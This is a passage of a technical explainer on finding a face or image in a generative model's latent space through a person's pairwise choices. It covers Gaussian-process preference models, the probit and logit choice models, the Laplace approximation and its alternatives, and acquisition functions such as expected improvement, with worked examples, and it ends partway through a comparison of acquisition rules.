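# Searching a Generative Model's Latent Space with a Person's Pairwise Choices

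## The search problem: an image generator and an unknown preference

An image generator is a model that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The list is the picture's latent code, and the set of all possible lists is the model's latent space. A generator trained on photographs of faces can produce a vast number of faces of people who don't exist, and a person who wants one particular face needs a code that produces it. One way to find that code is to search by pairwise comparison. A program shows two pictures, the person picks the better one, and the program uses all the picks so far to choose which codes to try next.

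*SwipeGANSpace* (Nakashima, Yang and Baba, 2024) gave fourteen people a task of this kind. Each participant made avatars for six occupations, including lawyer and teacher. They imagined a suitable face before each search, then only compared images, at most fifty per occupation.

Someone with a lawyer's face in mind could first try a written prompt, a drawing tool or sliders. A prompt fits many different images, and *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people can still tell which image is closer to the one they imagine after rewording the prompt has stopped helping. Drawing takes skill, and *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search* (Chong et al., 2019) reports that novices with a drawing-based tool often failed to render the image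 they wanted. Sliders give direct control over a face generator's code, but that code can have 512 numbers, and *GimmBO* (Liu, Ling and Jacobson, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people do much worse with more than five to ten sliders.

### What the numbers are

The 512 comes from StyleGAN, a face generator introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018). It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which means it is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. To make a picture, a program draws 512 random numbers, $z$, and an eight-layer "mapping network" converts them into another 512 numbers, $w$. An eighteen-layer "synthesis network" then builds the picture, from a 4×4 grid up to 1,024×1,024 pixels, and at every layer $w$ sets the strength of each image feature. The coarse layers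 control pose, face shape and eyeglasses, and the fine layers mostly control the colours.

A search could use either list, but $w$ is the better choice. Karras and colleagues illustrate why with an example in which the training photographs include no long-haired men. The numbers in $z$ follow a fixed random distribution, and the pictures they produce have to match the training set, so no region of $z$ can be left over for long-haired men. The relation between $z$ and the visible features has to bend around this missing combination, so a straight step through $z$ tends to change sex and hair length together. No fixed distribution constrains $w$, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. A straight step in $w$ is more likely to change one feature, and to change it gradually. Gradual change matters because the search methods below assume that nearby codes give pictures the person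 likes about equally.

StyleGAN also adds random noise to the pixels at each layer, which moves individual hairs but doesn't change identity or pose. A program has to hold this noise fixed for the same $w$ to give the same picture every time.

Diffusion models work differently. During training, a program mixes a real picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in changing proportions,

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1.$$

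The picture's weight $a_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a prompt. Latent diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image to save computation. If the prompt is fixed and the denoising steps add no randomness, the starting noise determines the picture, so the noise can serve as the latent code.

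It is an awkward thing to search, since it has as many entries as the compressed image, and researchers have looked for shorter lists elsewhere in the model. Rajagopalan and colleagues use a few parameters that warp the model's attention features, the internal arrays through which one part of the image influences another. Liu and colleagues use the weights on adapters, which are add-on sets of changes to a model's parameters that people train to give it, say, a papercraft style. With base parameters $\theta_0$ and adapters $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$, the blended model is

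$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\Delta_i,$$

and the search is over $w_1,\dots,w_n$, typically twenty to thirty numbers between 0 and 1. These lists are not latent codes in the strict sense. For the search they do the same job, and the letter $w$ can stand for all of them.

### The problem stated

Nakashima and colleagues write the task as

$$w^* = \arg\max_{w \in W}\; g(s(w)).$$

Here $W$ is the latent space, $s$ is the generator (StyleGAN's synthesis network, in their case) and $g$ is the preference function, which scores each picture by how much the person likes it. The objective is the composite $f(w) = g(s(w))$. The letters vary between papers. Liu and colleagues use $g$ for the generator and $f$ for the preference, while Karras and colleagues use $f$ for the mapping network and $g$ for the synthesis network.

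A program can run the fixed generator as often as needed, but the preference function is unknown, and the only way to learn about it is to show the person a picture and wait for a response. Rajagopalan and colleagues put the typical limit at about fifty questions. It is also an assumption that a fixed $g$ exists, giving each picture one number that stays the same throughout a session.

The standard way to maximise a function of 512 variables is to compute its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and step that way. By the chain rule,

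$$\nabla f(w) = J_s(w)^{\top}\,\nabla g(s(w)).$$

The matrix $J_s$ describes how each pixel changes with each number in the code. Because $s$ is a neural network, ordinary software can compute products with $J_s$. The other factor, $\nabla g$, describes how the person's liking would change with each colour value of each pixel. For a 1,024×1,024 picture, it has more than three million entries, which no one can report, so a differentiable generator doesn't help on its own.

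The gradient does help when a network replaces the person, because both of its factors can then be computed. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes a method that uses automatic image scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2. The method passes the gradient back through the generation steps, or in one variant through only the last step. The gradient there adjusts the generator's weights, but the same calculation could adjust $w$. However, such a scorer has learned what people tend to like, which may have little to do with the lawyer this person has in mind.

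Estimating the gradient by nudging the code is also impractical. Nudging each of the 512 numbers in turn takes at least 512 questions per step, ten times the whole budget. The person would also have to compare two nearly identical pictures each time, which participants in the avatar study complained about.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

The program could ask the person to rate each image out of ten, which would give a direct but noisy measurement of $f$. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) argue against ratings because, besides the effort involved, a person's scale drifts over time and early examples anchor it.

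Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, measured effects of this kind on faces. Twenty-five women rated the attractiveness of 80 photographs of men from 1 to 8, twice, in random order. The researchers predicted each rating from the face's average rating by a separate group, the participant's previous rating, and the previous face's average rating by that group. The standardised weights were 0.52, 0.21 and −0.11 respectively. So a high rating tended to raise the next rating, while an attractive face made the next face seem less attractive. The first effect appeared in 24 of the 25 participants and the second in all of them.

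Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, found that the order of images did not affect the variance of people's beauty ratings when the images came from different categories of object. This seems to conflict with the result of Huang and colleagues, but that result is probably the better guide for a search through a face generator, which shows only faces, often similar ones. Pombo and colleagues also treat a rating as one draw from a range of answers the same person might have given to the same image. Comparisons don't remove this variation, and only spare the person from having to keep a numerical scale steady.

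Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people answer more accurately when they compare two items than when they give numbers. They ran seven tasks on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people randomly assigned to give numbers or to pick the larger of two. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' error rates in the same way.

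| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
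| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing did better than scoring on every task. This is odd, because anyone who can score two items can also order them, and the scores should contain at least as much information. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one in their heads. However, the comparing group saw the questions in pairs and so probably gave fewer answers, which would account for part of the time saved. The gains were also only 2 and 5 percentage points on the taglines and the search results, the tasks closest to taste. These tasks have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between participants.

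However, each comparison gives at most one bit of information, far less than a mark out of a hundred can. Shah and colleagues derive the lowest achievable estimation error for $d$ items and $n$ answers. With scores, it is $d\sigma_c^2/n$ per item, where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in a score. With comparisons, the error shrinks at the same rate in $n$, but the constant is different and depends on the noise in a comparison. Comparing gives a lower error only when the comparison noise is low enough.

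More recently, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same fifteen experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by rating. Agreement between experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The gap tended to be wider for more subjective qualities, and it remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that people worked faster and agreed more when they used comparisons to judge how well captions matched images. A search for one person's lawyer requires that person's choices to be consistent with each other, which is not quite the same as agreement between people. The face-rating experiment is more directly relevant to that consistency, but it had no comparison condition.

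### What an answer reveals

An error-free comparison reveals only the order of two values. Suppose one person's liking for faces A, B and C is 1, 2 and 3, and another's is 10, 11 and 500. Both will give the same answer to every comparison of these faces. More generally, for any strictly increasing function $h$, $h(g(x)) > h(g(x'))$ exactly when $g(x) > g(x')$, so no number of error-free comparisons can distinguish $g$ from $h(g)$.

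This is harmless for the search, because $g$ and $h(g)$ have their maximum at the same picture. It does matter for judging how good that picture is, which is why Zhao and colleagues had to reintroduce ratings to put their comparison-based ranking on a five-point scale.

Real answers contain errors, and the errors are informative. A person who would pick image A over image B 95 times in 100 presumably sees a bigger difference between them than one who would pick A 55 times. A choice model is a formula for the probability of each answer given the values of the two images. It lets us use the answers to estimate how far apart those values are, as well as which is higher.

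### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

The program has fifty answers and no gradient, so it has to make informed guesses about unseen pictures. Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for this situation, combines a probabilistic model of $f$ with an acquisition function, a rule that scores each untried code by how useful its picture would be to show next.

The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. For every code it gives a mean, which is the best guess at $f$ there, and a standard deviation around that guess. The assumption that nearby codes have similar values enters through a kernel. Brochu and colleagues begin with

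$$k(w,w') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\lVert w-w'\rVert^2\right),$$

which equals 1 when the two codes coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose the values at some codes are known, and write them as a vector $\mathbf f$. Let $\mathbf K$ hold the kernel between every pair of those codes and $\mathbf k$ the kernel between each of them and a new code $w$. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction at $w$ is

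$$\mu(w) = \mathbf k^\top \mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf f, \qquad \sigma^2(w) = 1 - \mathbf k^\top \mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf k.$$

For example, a code might have a single number, perhaps the apparent age of the lawyer on a scale from 0 to 5. If the value is 0.4 at position 0 and 1.0 at position 2, the mean can be plotted as a curve through those two points, with a shaded band one standard deviation either side. The band has zero width at the two known points. At position 1, between them, the formulas give 0.75 ± 0.59. At position 3, with a known point on only one side, they give 0.59 ± 0.79. By position 5, the mean is almost zero and the band is about as wide as it was before any data. Position 1 has the highest mean of the three, but the top of the band is slightly higher at position 3 (1.38 against 1.34), so a rule that chooses by the top of the band would try position 3 next.

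With pairwise answers the program never receives the 0.4 or the 1.0. It has to infer such values from the choices, and since they remain estimates the band no longer closes completely at pictures the person has already seen. This version of the method is preferential Bayesian optimisation, and it runs as a loop:

1. Show. The program picks two codes, at random to begin with, and the generator turns them into pictures.
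2. Choose. The person says which picture is better.
3. Update. The program adds the answer to the earlier ones and refits the Gaussian process to all of them.
4. Propose. The acquisition function scores candidate codes, and the best-scoring one becomes the next picture.

The first two steps differ between systems. Nakashima and colleagues designed theirs for phones. It shows one picture at a time, and the person swipes right if they prefer it to the previous picture or left if they prefer the previous one. Liu and colleagues show a batch of pictures that includes the current favourite and ask the person to rank them. The loop ends when the person is satisfied with a picture or the budget of questions runs out.

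## How comparisons become estimated values

After ten questions, the program has a list of ten choices, such as picture 2 over picture 1 and picture 2 over picture 3. It combines the Gaussian process with a choice model to turn this list into a mean and a standard deviation for every latent code, including codes whose pictures the person hasn't seen.

### From a gap in value to a probability

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare noisy impressions. Let $a$ and $b$ be the codes of two pictures. When the person looks at the first picture, their impression of it is $f(a)+\delta_a$, where $\delta_a$ is random noise from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The second picture gets its own independent noise $\delta_b$, and the person picks whichever impression is higher. The difference $\delta_b-\delta_a$ is also Gaussian, with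 variance $2\sigma^2$, so

$$P(a \succ b) = P\big(\delta_b-\delta_a < f(a)-f(b)\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(a)-f(b)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $x$. The formula is called the probit model. The probability of picking A over B is 50% if their values are equal, 76% if A's value is higher by $\sigma$, and 92% if it is higher by $2\sigma$. The formula can also be used to estimate the gap in value from how often a person picks A. Picking A 95 times in 100 implies a gap of $2.33\sigma$, and picking it 55 times in 100 implies a gap of $0.18\sigma$.

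The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $\pi$ and sets the probability that $a$ wins to $\pi_a/(\pi_a+\pi_b)$. Chess ratings use the same formula. Writing each strength as $\pi=e^{f}$ turns it into the logit model,

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(a)-f(b))}}.$$

This too can come from noisy impressions, if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. With $d=f(a)-f(b)$, averaging over the noise on $b$ gives

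$$P(a\succ b)=1-\int e^{-x}\exp\!\big(-e^{-x}(1+e^{d})\big)\,dx = 1-\frac{1}{1+e^{d}},$$

where $x$ now stands for the noise on $b$ and the integral is the probability that $b$ wins. The result is the logit formula again.

The two models are hard to tell apart from data. With $\sigma$ at about 1.2, their curves stay within about one percentage point of each other everywhere. They differ in the probabilities they assign to very unlikely answers. At a gap of 6.8, the logit model gives the worse picture a chance of about one in 900, and the matching probit model gives it about one in 30,000. One mistaken swipe between a picture the person loves and one they hate can therefore distort probit estimates more. This matters less in practice because programmers limit the extremes. For example, BoTorch, a Bayesian optimisation library from Meta, caps the scaled gap in its probit model at 3, so no answer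 gets a probability below about 0.13%.

The logit model extends easily to a choice among several images, but it lacks the probit model's exact solution.

### The most probable values

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined Thurstone's model with a Gaussian process, and most later systems follow their method. It starts with the codes that have appeared in at least one comparison. Before any answers, their values $\mathbf f$ have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\mathbf K$, the matrix of kernel values between them. If $a_k$ is the winner of comparison $k$ and $b_k$ the loser, Bayes' rule gives

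$$P(\mathbf f \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; P(\mathbf f)\,\prod_{k} P(a_k \succ b_k \mid \mathbf f).$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the noise in each comparison is independent. This assumption is doubtful when one picture appears many times, as the current favourite usually does. A badly drawn ear might put the person off that picture every time, even though almost the same face without the fault would have done well.

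In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) simulated preferences for room temperatures. They gave each temperature one fixed error and generated 80 comparisons. The ordinary probit model fitted the errors as if they were part of the preference, and its uncertainty was too small. A version with one error per item, shared across that item's comparisons, avoided this. The two versions are equivalent if each item appears in only one comparison.

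The next step is to find the values with the highest probability given the choices. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a search for the minimum of

$$S(\mathbf f) = -\sum_k \ln P(a_k \succ b_k \mid \mathbf f) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbf f^\top \mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf f .$$

The sum is large when the values make the person's actual choices improbable. The other term is large when values are far from zero or when neighbouring codes have very different values. Without this other term, one choice would push the winner's value to infinity, because a larger gap between the winner's value and the loser's always makes that choice more probable.

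Chu and Ghahramani prove that $S$ is convex, so it has no false minima in which the calculation could get stuck. They find the lowest point with Newton's method, which fits a quadratic bowl to $S$ at the current guess, jumps to the bottom of the bowl and repeats:

$$\mathbf f \leftarrow \mathbf f - (\mathbf K^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}\,\nabla S(\mathbf f).$$

Here $\Lambda$ holds the second derivatives of the sum over choices.

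At the minimum $\nabla S$ is zero, and rearranging that condition gives an estimate for any code $w$, whether or not the person has seen its picture:

$$\hat f(w) = \sum_k r_k\,\big[k(w,a_k)-k(w,b_k)\big].$$

Each choice raises a code's value according to its similarity to the winner and lowers it according to its similarity to the loser. The weight $r_k$ measures how surprising the choice still is under the fitted values. In the logit model, it is the probability of the answer the person didn't give, $1-P(a_k\succ b_k)$.

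### One choice, worked through

Suppose the person has made one choice, $a$ over $b$, and the program uses the logit model. Both codes have a prior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0. The gap $d=f(a)-f(b)$ then has prior variance $v=1+1-0=2$. In terms of the gap alone, the function to minimise is $\ln(1+e^{-d})+d^2/(2v)$, and its slope is zero when

$$\frac{d}{v}=\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}.$$

The left side grows as the gap moves away from its prior mean of zero. The right side is the probability of the opposite answer, which shrinks as the gap widens. At $d=0.5$ the two sides are 0.25 and 0.38, so the gap should be wider. At $d=1$ they are 0.50 and 0.27, so it should be narrower. They are equal at $d\approx0.67$, where both are about 0.34.

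This 0.34 is the weight $r$ in the formula for $\hat f$. The winner's value is $0.34\times(1-0)=+0.34$, and the loser's is $0.34\times(0-1)=-0.34$. If a third code, whose picture the person has never seen, has a correlation of 0.5 with the winner and 0 with the loser, its value is $0.34\times(0.5-0)=0.17$.

If the two compared codes instead have a correlation of 0.9, which the kernel from the previous section gives at a distance of 0.46, the prior variance of the gap is only $1+1-1.8=0.2$. The same equation then gives $d\approx0.10$, with values of about $+0.05$ and $-0.05$. The two pictures are already likely to be nearly equal in value under the prior, so noise is a plausible explanation for the choice. Because the answer changes the estimates so little, near-identical pictures are a poor choice for a comparison.

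A second choice also changes the earlier estimates. In the example with uncorrelated codes, suppose the person now prefers a new picture $c$, uncorrelated with both $a$ and $b$, to the previous winner $a$. The values become $+0.40$ for $c$, 0 for $a$ and $-0.40$ for $b$. Picture $a$ has lost its lead over the average, and $c$ has an estimated lead of 0.80 over $b$, although the person never saw the two together. The swipe interface of Nakashima and colleagues depends on this kind of inference because the person only ever compares the current picture with the one before it.

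### Adding the uncertainty

The most probable values don't include a margin of error. If the program measured $f$ directly with Gaussian noise, the distribution of $\mathbf f$ would stay Gaussian and a formula would give the margin. But a choice multiplies the Gaussian by an S-shaped curve that suppresses one side, making the distribution lopsided.

Chu and Ghahramani replace it with a Gaussian by means of the Laplace approximation. They expand the logarithm of the distribution around its peak and drop every term beyond the quadratic. The result is a Gaussian centred on the most probable values $\hat{\mathbf f}$, with covariance $(\mathbf K^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}$. A sharply curved peak gives a small margin of error, and a flat one gives a large margin. For a new code $w$, with $\mathbf k$ the kernel between $w$ and the compared codes, the mean and variance are

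$$\mu(w)=\mathbf k^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\hat{\mathbf f},\qquad \operatorname{var}(w)=k(w,w)-\mathbf k^\top(\mathbf I+\Lambda\mathbf K)^{-1}\Lambda\,\mathbf k .$$

The mean has the same form as with direct measurements, except that the inferred values $\hat{\mathbf f}$ replace the measured ones.

In the first version of the example, after one choice between uncorrelated codes, the formulas give the following results.

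| Code | Correlation with winner | Correlation with loser | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1 | 0 | +0.34 ± 0.92 |
| Loser | 0 | 1 | −0.34 ± 0.92 |
| Unseen, similar to winner | 0.5 | 0 | +0.17 ± 0.98 |
| Unseen, unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |

One choice reduces the uncertainty very little. The standard deviation of the difference between the winner's and loser's values falls from 1.41 to 1.18, and the uncertainty in their sum does not change.

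The margin also affects predictions about later choices. In the probit model, the probability that the person will prefer code $p$ to code $q$ is

$$P(p\succ q)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(p)-\mu(q)}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+\operatorname{var}[f(p)-f(q)]}}\right).$$

The extra variance in the denominator pulls the prediction towards 50%. The logit model has no such formula, but a numerical calculation has the same effect. In the example, the estimated gap of 0.67 alone would give the winner a 66% chance of winning again if the question were repeated. Allowing for uncertainty in the gap lowers this to 63%.

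### Choosing the kernel settings

All these numbers depend on the kernel, especially its length-scale, the distance over which values stay similar. Under the kernel used so far, two codes 1.18 apart have a correlation of 0.5, and one choice between them produces a gap of 0.40 between their estimated values. If the length-scale doubles, the correlation rises to 0.84 and the gap shrinks to 0.15.

Chu and Ghahramani choose the settings by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the whole list of choices after averaging over all possible values. The Laplace approximation gives

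$$P(\text{choices}\mid\text{settings})\approx e^{-S(\hat{\mathbf f})}\,\lvert\mathbf I+\mathbf K\Lambda\rvert^{-1/2}.$$

The exponential is larger when the fitted values explain the choices well. The determinant penalises settings flexible enough to explain almost any list of choices. A program can follow the gradient of this expression to the best settings. It can also fit a separate length-scale for each number in the code, so that a number that doesn't affect the person's choices gets a very long one.

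Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five datasets with a known numerical target, such as house prices, and used the targets to decide the winner of each pair. They trained on 100 to 1,000 random pairs, tested on 20,000 others and repeated this 20 times. With a single length-scale, the Gaussian process got 12.1% to 17.8% of test pairs wrong. A support vector machine, an older method that treats each pair as a classification problem, got 13.3% to 20.4% wrong, and its error was significantly higher on three of the five datasets.

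Separate length-scales had mixed results. They reduced the error on Boston house prices from 12.9% to 10.4%, with 700 pairs and 13 input numbers. On a chemical dataset with only 100 pairs and 27 input numbers, they raised the error from 14.4% to 16.6%. An image search has about fifty answers and possibly 512 numbers, so fitting all the length-scales freely would probably do worse still. The comparisons in these tests also came from recorded numbers, which lack the inconsistency of human taste.

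Computing time is less of a problem. It grows with the cube of the number of different pictures, but a session of fifty questions involves at most a hundred, and comparing the same pictures again adds almost no time.

Nakashima and colleagues used BoTorch's implementation of this method, PairwiseGP, with its default settings. PairwiseGP finds the most probable values, starting from a guess based on how often each picture has won. By default, each input has its own length-scale, and a prior that peaks at about 0.52 discourages extreme length-scales. Rajagopalan and colleagues start from a logit version, also with a Laplace approximation, and extend it to questions with more than two images.

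### What the numbers mean

The choice model uses only differences between values, so adding 100 to every value would leave every choice probability unchanged. The winner's $+0.34$ and the loser's $-0.34$ therefore don't indicate mild approval and mild dislike. The values centre on zero because the prior mean is zero. Someone who loved both pictures would produce the same $\pm0.34$ as someone who hated both, if they made the same choice.

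The scale is also partly a convention. Multiplying all the values, the noise $\sigma$ and the prior standard deviation by ten changes nothing in the probit formula. Only the ratio of the prior standard deviation to the noise matters, so BoTorch fixes $\sigma$ at 1 and adjusts the kernel's variance instead. A gap of 1 between two pictures' values then means the person would pick the higher-valued picture 76% of the time. In the logit model a gap of 1 means 73%, so values from the two models are not directly comparable.

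That ratio can be estimated from the choices only if they contain errors. Error-free choices give only an order, so for that case Benavoli and Azzimonti set the kernel's variance to 1. Even when there are errors, a short search that rarely repeats a question provides little evidence about their rate, so the prior assumptions probably still strongly influence the scale.

The gap between two pictures' estimated values measures how reliably the person would choose one over the other. A large gap could come from strong feelings or from very steady judgement, and we can't tell these apart from the choices alone. Comparing two people's estimated values is therefore a risky way to judge which of them cares more about the result.

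The amount of evidence also affects the values. In the worked example, one choice gave a gap of 0.67. If the person made the same choice twice, the gap would be 1.04, and after ten times it would be 2.13, even though their liking for the pictures hadn't changed. A picture can therefore have a value near zero because the person finds it average or because the program has almost no evidence about it. The standard deviation distinguishes these cases, so it needs to be accurate.

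### How good is the approximation?

The Laplace approximation can get both the mean and the standard deviation wrong. For one choice between two uncorrelated codes, the probit model is simple enough to work out exactly. The exact mean and variance of the gap are

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{v}{\sqrt{v+2\sigma^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad v-\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{v^2}{v+2\sigma^2}.$$

With $v=2$ as before, they compare with the Laplace approximation as follows.

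| Noise $\sigma$ | Gap, Laplace | Gap, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 ± 1.15 | 0.80 ± 1.17 |
| 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.50 | 1.13 ± 0.86 |

The Laplace approximation is fairly good when the noise is as large as the prior spread, but it is badly off when the answers are almost free of errors, because a more reliable answer then produces a smaller estimated gap. A nearly error-free choice rules out negative gaps but reveals little about the size of a positive gap. The exact distribution is therefore close to the right half of a bell curve, which is highest near zero although most of its area lies further out. The Laplace approximation centers its Gaussian on that peak, so its estimate is too small. The lower row is an extreme case, equivalent to the largest kernel variance that BoTorch's default limits allow.

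Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, found the same problem in an example with seven comparisons, where the Laplace approximation underestimated both the mean and the spread. They also proved that the exact distribution is a skew Gaussian process, a family that includes ordinary Gaussian processes and adds parameters for lopsidedness. Under the probit model, each answer amounts to an inequality, $f(a)+\delta_a>f(b)+\delta_b$. The values $f$ and the noise $\delta$ are jointly Gaussian, and conditioning on the answers removes the parts of that Gaussian that violate any of the inequalities.

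The exact distribution has a formula, but its averages involve integrals with as many dimensions as there are comparisons. Programs estimate them by sampling. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a method called linear elliptical slice sampling:

1. Start from a set of values that satisfies all the inequalities.
2. Draw a second set from the Gaussian without the inequalities.
3. Draw an ellipse through the two sets and calculate which parts of it satisfy the inequalities.
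4. Pick a random point on those parts as the next sample, and repeat.

Every point picked this way is valid, so no sample is discarded. The average of the samples estimates the mean at each code, and their spread gives the uncertainty, which need not be symmetrical. Benavoli and Azzimonti drew 60,000 samples in a small example with 19 error-free comparisons of room temperatures.

Expectation propagation is a middle option that, like the Laplace approximation, produces a Gaussian, but it tries to match the mean and variance of the exact distribution instead of its peak. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) compares the two on a related problem with yes-or-no labels, where expectation propagation usually covered the exact distribution better.

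The better approximation also appears to help the search. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga report that the skew version found good solutions faster than the Laplace version on their benchmarks and took less computing time. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) reports better results than both Laplace and expectation propagation in Bayesian optimisation. Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, confirmed that Gaussian approximations can give inaccurate probabilities for the next comparison. However, they found that even after they made sampling more efficient, it can be too slow in practice, which matters when a person is waiting for the next picture.

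Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, avoids sampling by working with one answer at a time. After each choice, the method calculates the exact mean and covariance that the choice implies and treats a Gaussian with that mean and covariance as the prior for the next choice. If $m$ is the current mean, $C$ the current covariance, $a$ the winner and $b$ the loser, the new mean is

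$$m'(w)=m(w)+\frac{C(w,a)-C(w,b)}{r}\cdot\frac{\phi(\eta/r)}{\Phi(\eta/r)},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve, $\eta=m(a)-m(b)$ is the predicted gap and $r^2=\operatorname{var}[f(a)-f(b)]+2\sigma^2$. As with the most probable values, an answer raises codes similar to the winner and lowers codes similar to the loser. The size of the change depends on the surprise. At $\eta/r=-1$, when the model had favoured the loser, the last factor is 1.53. At $\eta/r=+1$, when it had favoured the winner, the factor is 0.29.

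Each update takes about as much computation as one in ordinary Gaussian process regression. It treats the previous approximation as exact, so errors could build up over a session. These errors depend on the distance between the two codes being compared, and comparing close codes has a stabilising effect. Ryzhov therefore sometimes replaces a proposed pair with a closer pair on the line between the two codes, and proves that the estimates then converge to the true function, up to a constant that comparisons can't reveal. This guarantee may not mean much after only fifty questions, but the update is exact for the first answer and simple to compute afterwards.

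*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses the Laplace approximation despite its faults, partly because it also gives formulas for the slope and curvature of $f$. For an image search, the noise level is probably the best guide to whether the approximation is acceptable. People who often contradict themselves are closer to the upper row of the table, where Laplace loses little accuracy. With a very consistent person, the program could considerably underestimate how much better the winning picture might be.

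### Letting the person say "much better"

A plain choice gives the same information whether the person found it easy or agonising. A program could also ask how much better the winner is. In Thurstone's model, the person might say "much better" when the difference between their two impressions exceeds some threshold $\tau$, and "slightly better" when it is positive but smaller. The probabilities of the two answers in favour of $a$ are

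$$P(\text{much})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),\qquad P(\text{slightly})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

These probabilities go into the product, and the rest of the method works as before. For two uncorrelated codes with $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=2$, the exact mean of the gap is 1.53 after "much better" and 0.46 after "slightly better". A plain "better" gives 0.80, which is the average of the two weighted by how often each answer would occur.

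*Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) lets people indicate how strongly they prefer one option to another, using any number within fixed limits. The method models these numbers with a variant of the Beta distribution, which describes quantities within a fixed range, and again uses a Gaussian process with a Laplace approximation. On synthetic data, it learned faster than the same approach with plain choices, even when the answers contained noise.

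That result is encouraging, but a real person's answers may be harder to handle than synthetic noise. The person has to keep a steady threshold for "much better", and it could drift as the pictures improve. Late in a search, when all the faces look roughly right, the person might call a small improvement "much better", even if only a dramatic one got that answer at the start. A model with a fixed $\tau$ would then overestimate the late gaps, while the drift would not affect plain choices.

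## Choosing which images to show next

After each answer, the program has a mean and a standard deviation for every code and has to pick the next picture. The code with the highest mean is a safe choice, but it usually lies close to pictures the person has already seen. A code with a large standard deviation could produce a much better face or an awful one. Most systems balance the mean against the standard deviation with an acquisition function calculated from the fitted model. Other methods don't model what the person likes. They show variations on the current picture and move the code towards the ones the person liked.

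### Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound

Call the shown picture with the highest mean the favourite, and write its mean as $\mu^+$. If a new picture turns out worse than the favourite, the person can keep the favourite, so only values above $\mu^+$ count as a gain. Averaging that gain over the model's uncertainty gives the expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(w)=\big(\mu(w)-\mu^+\big)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma(w)\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu(w)-\mu^+}{\sigma(w)}.$$

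Here $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation at $w$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that the new picture beats the favourite. The upper confidence bound is simpler:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(w)=\mu(w)+\beta\,\sigma(w).$$

It ranks codes by their predicted value plus $\beta$ standard deviations. The earlier example with the lawyer's age used this rule with $\beta=1$, choosing by the top of the shaded band.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the favourite has a mean of 0.5 and there are two candidates, face A and face B.

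| | Face A | Face B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 0.1 ± 0.8 |
| Chance of beating the favourite | 75% | 31% |
| Expected improvement | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Upper confidence bound, $\beta=2$ | 1.3 | 1.7 |

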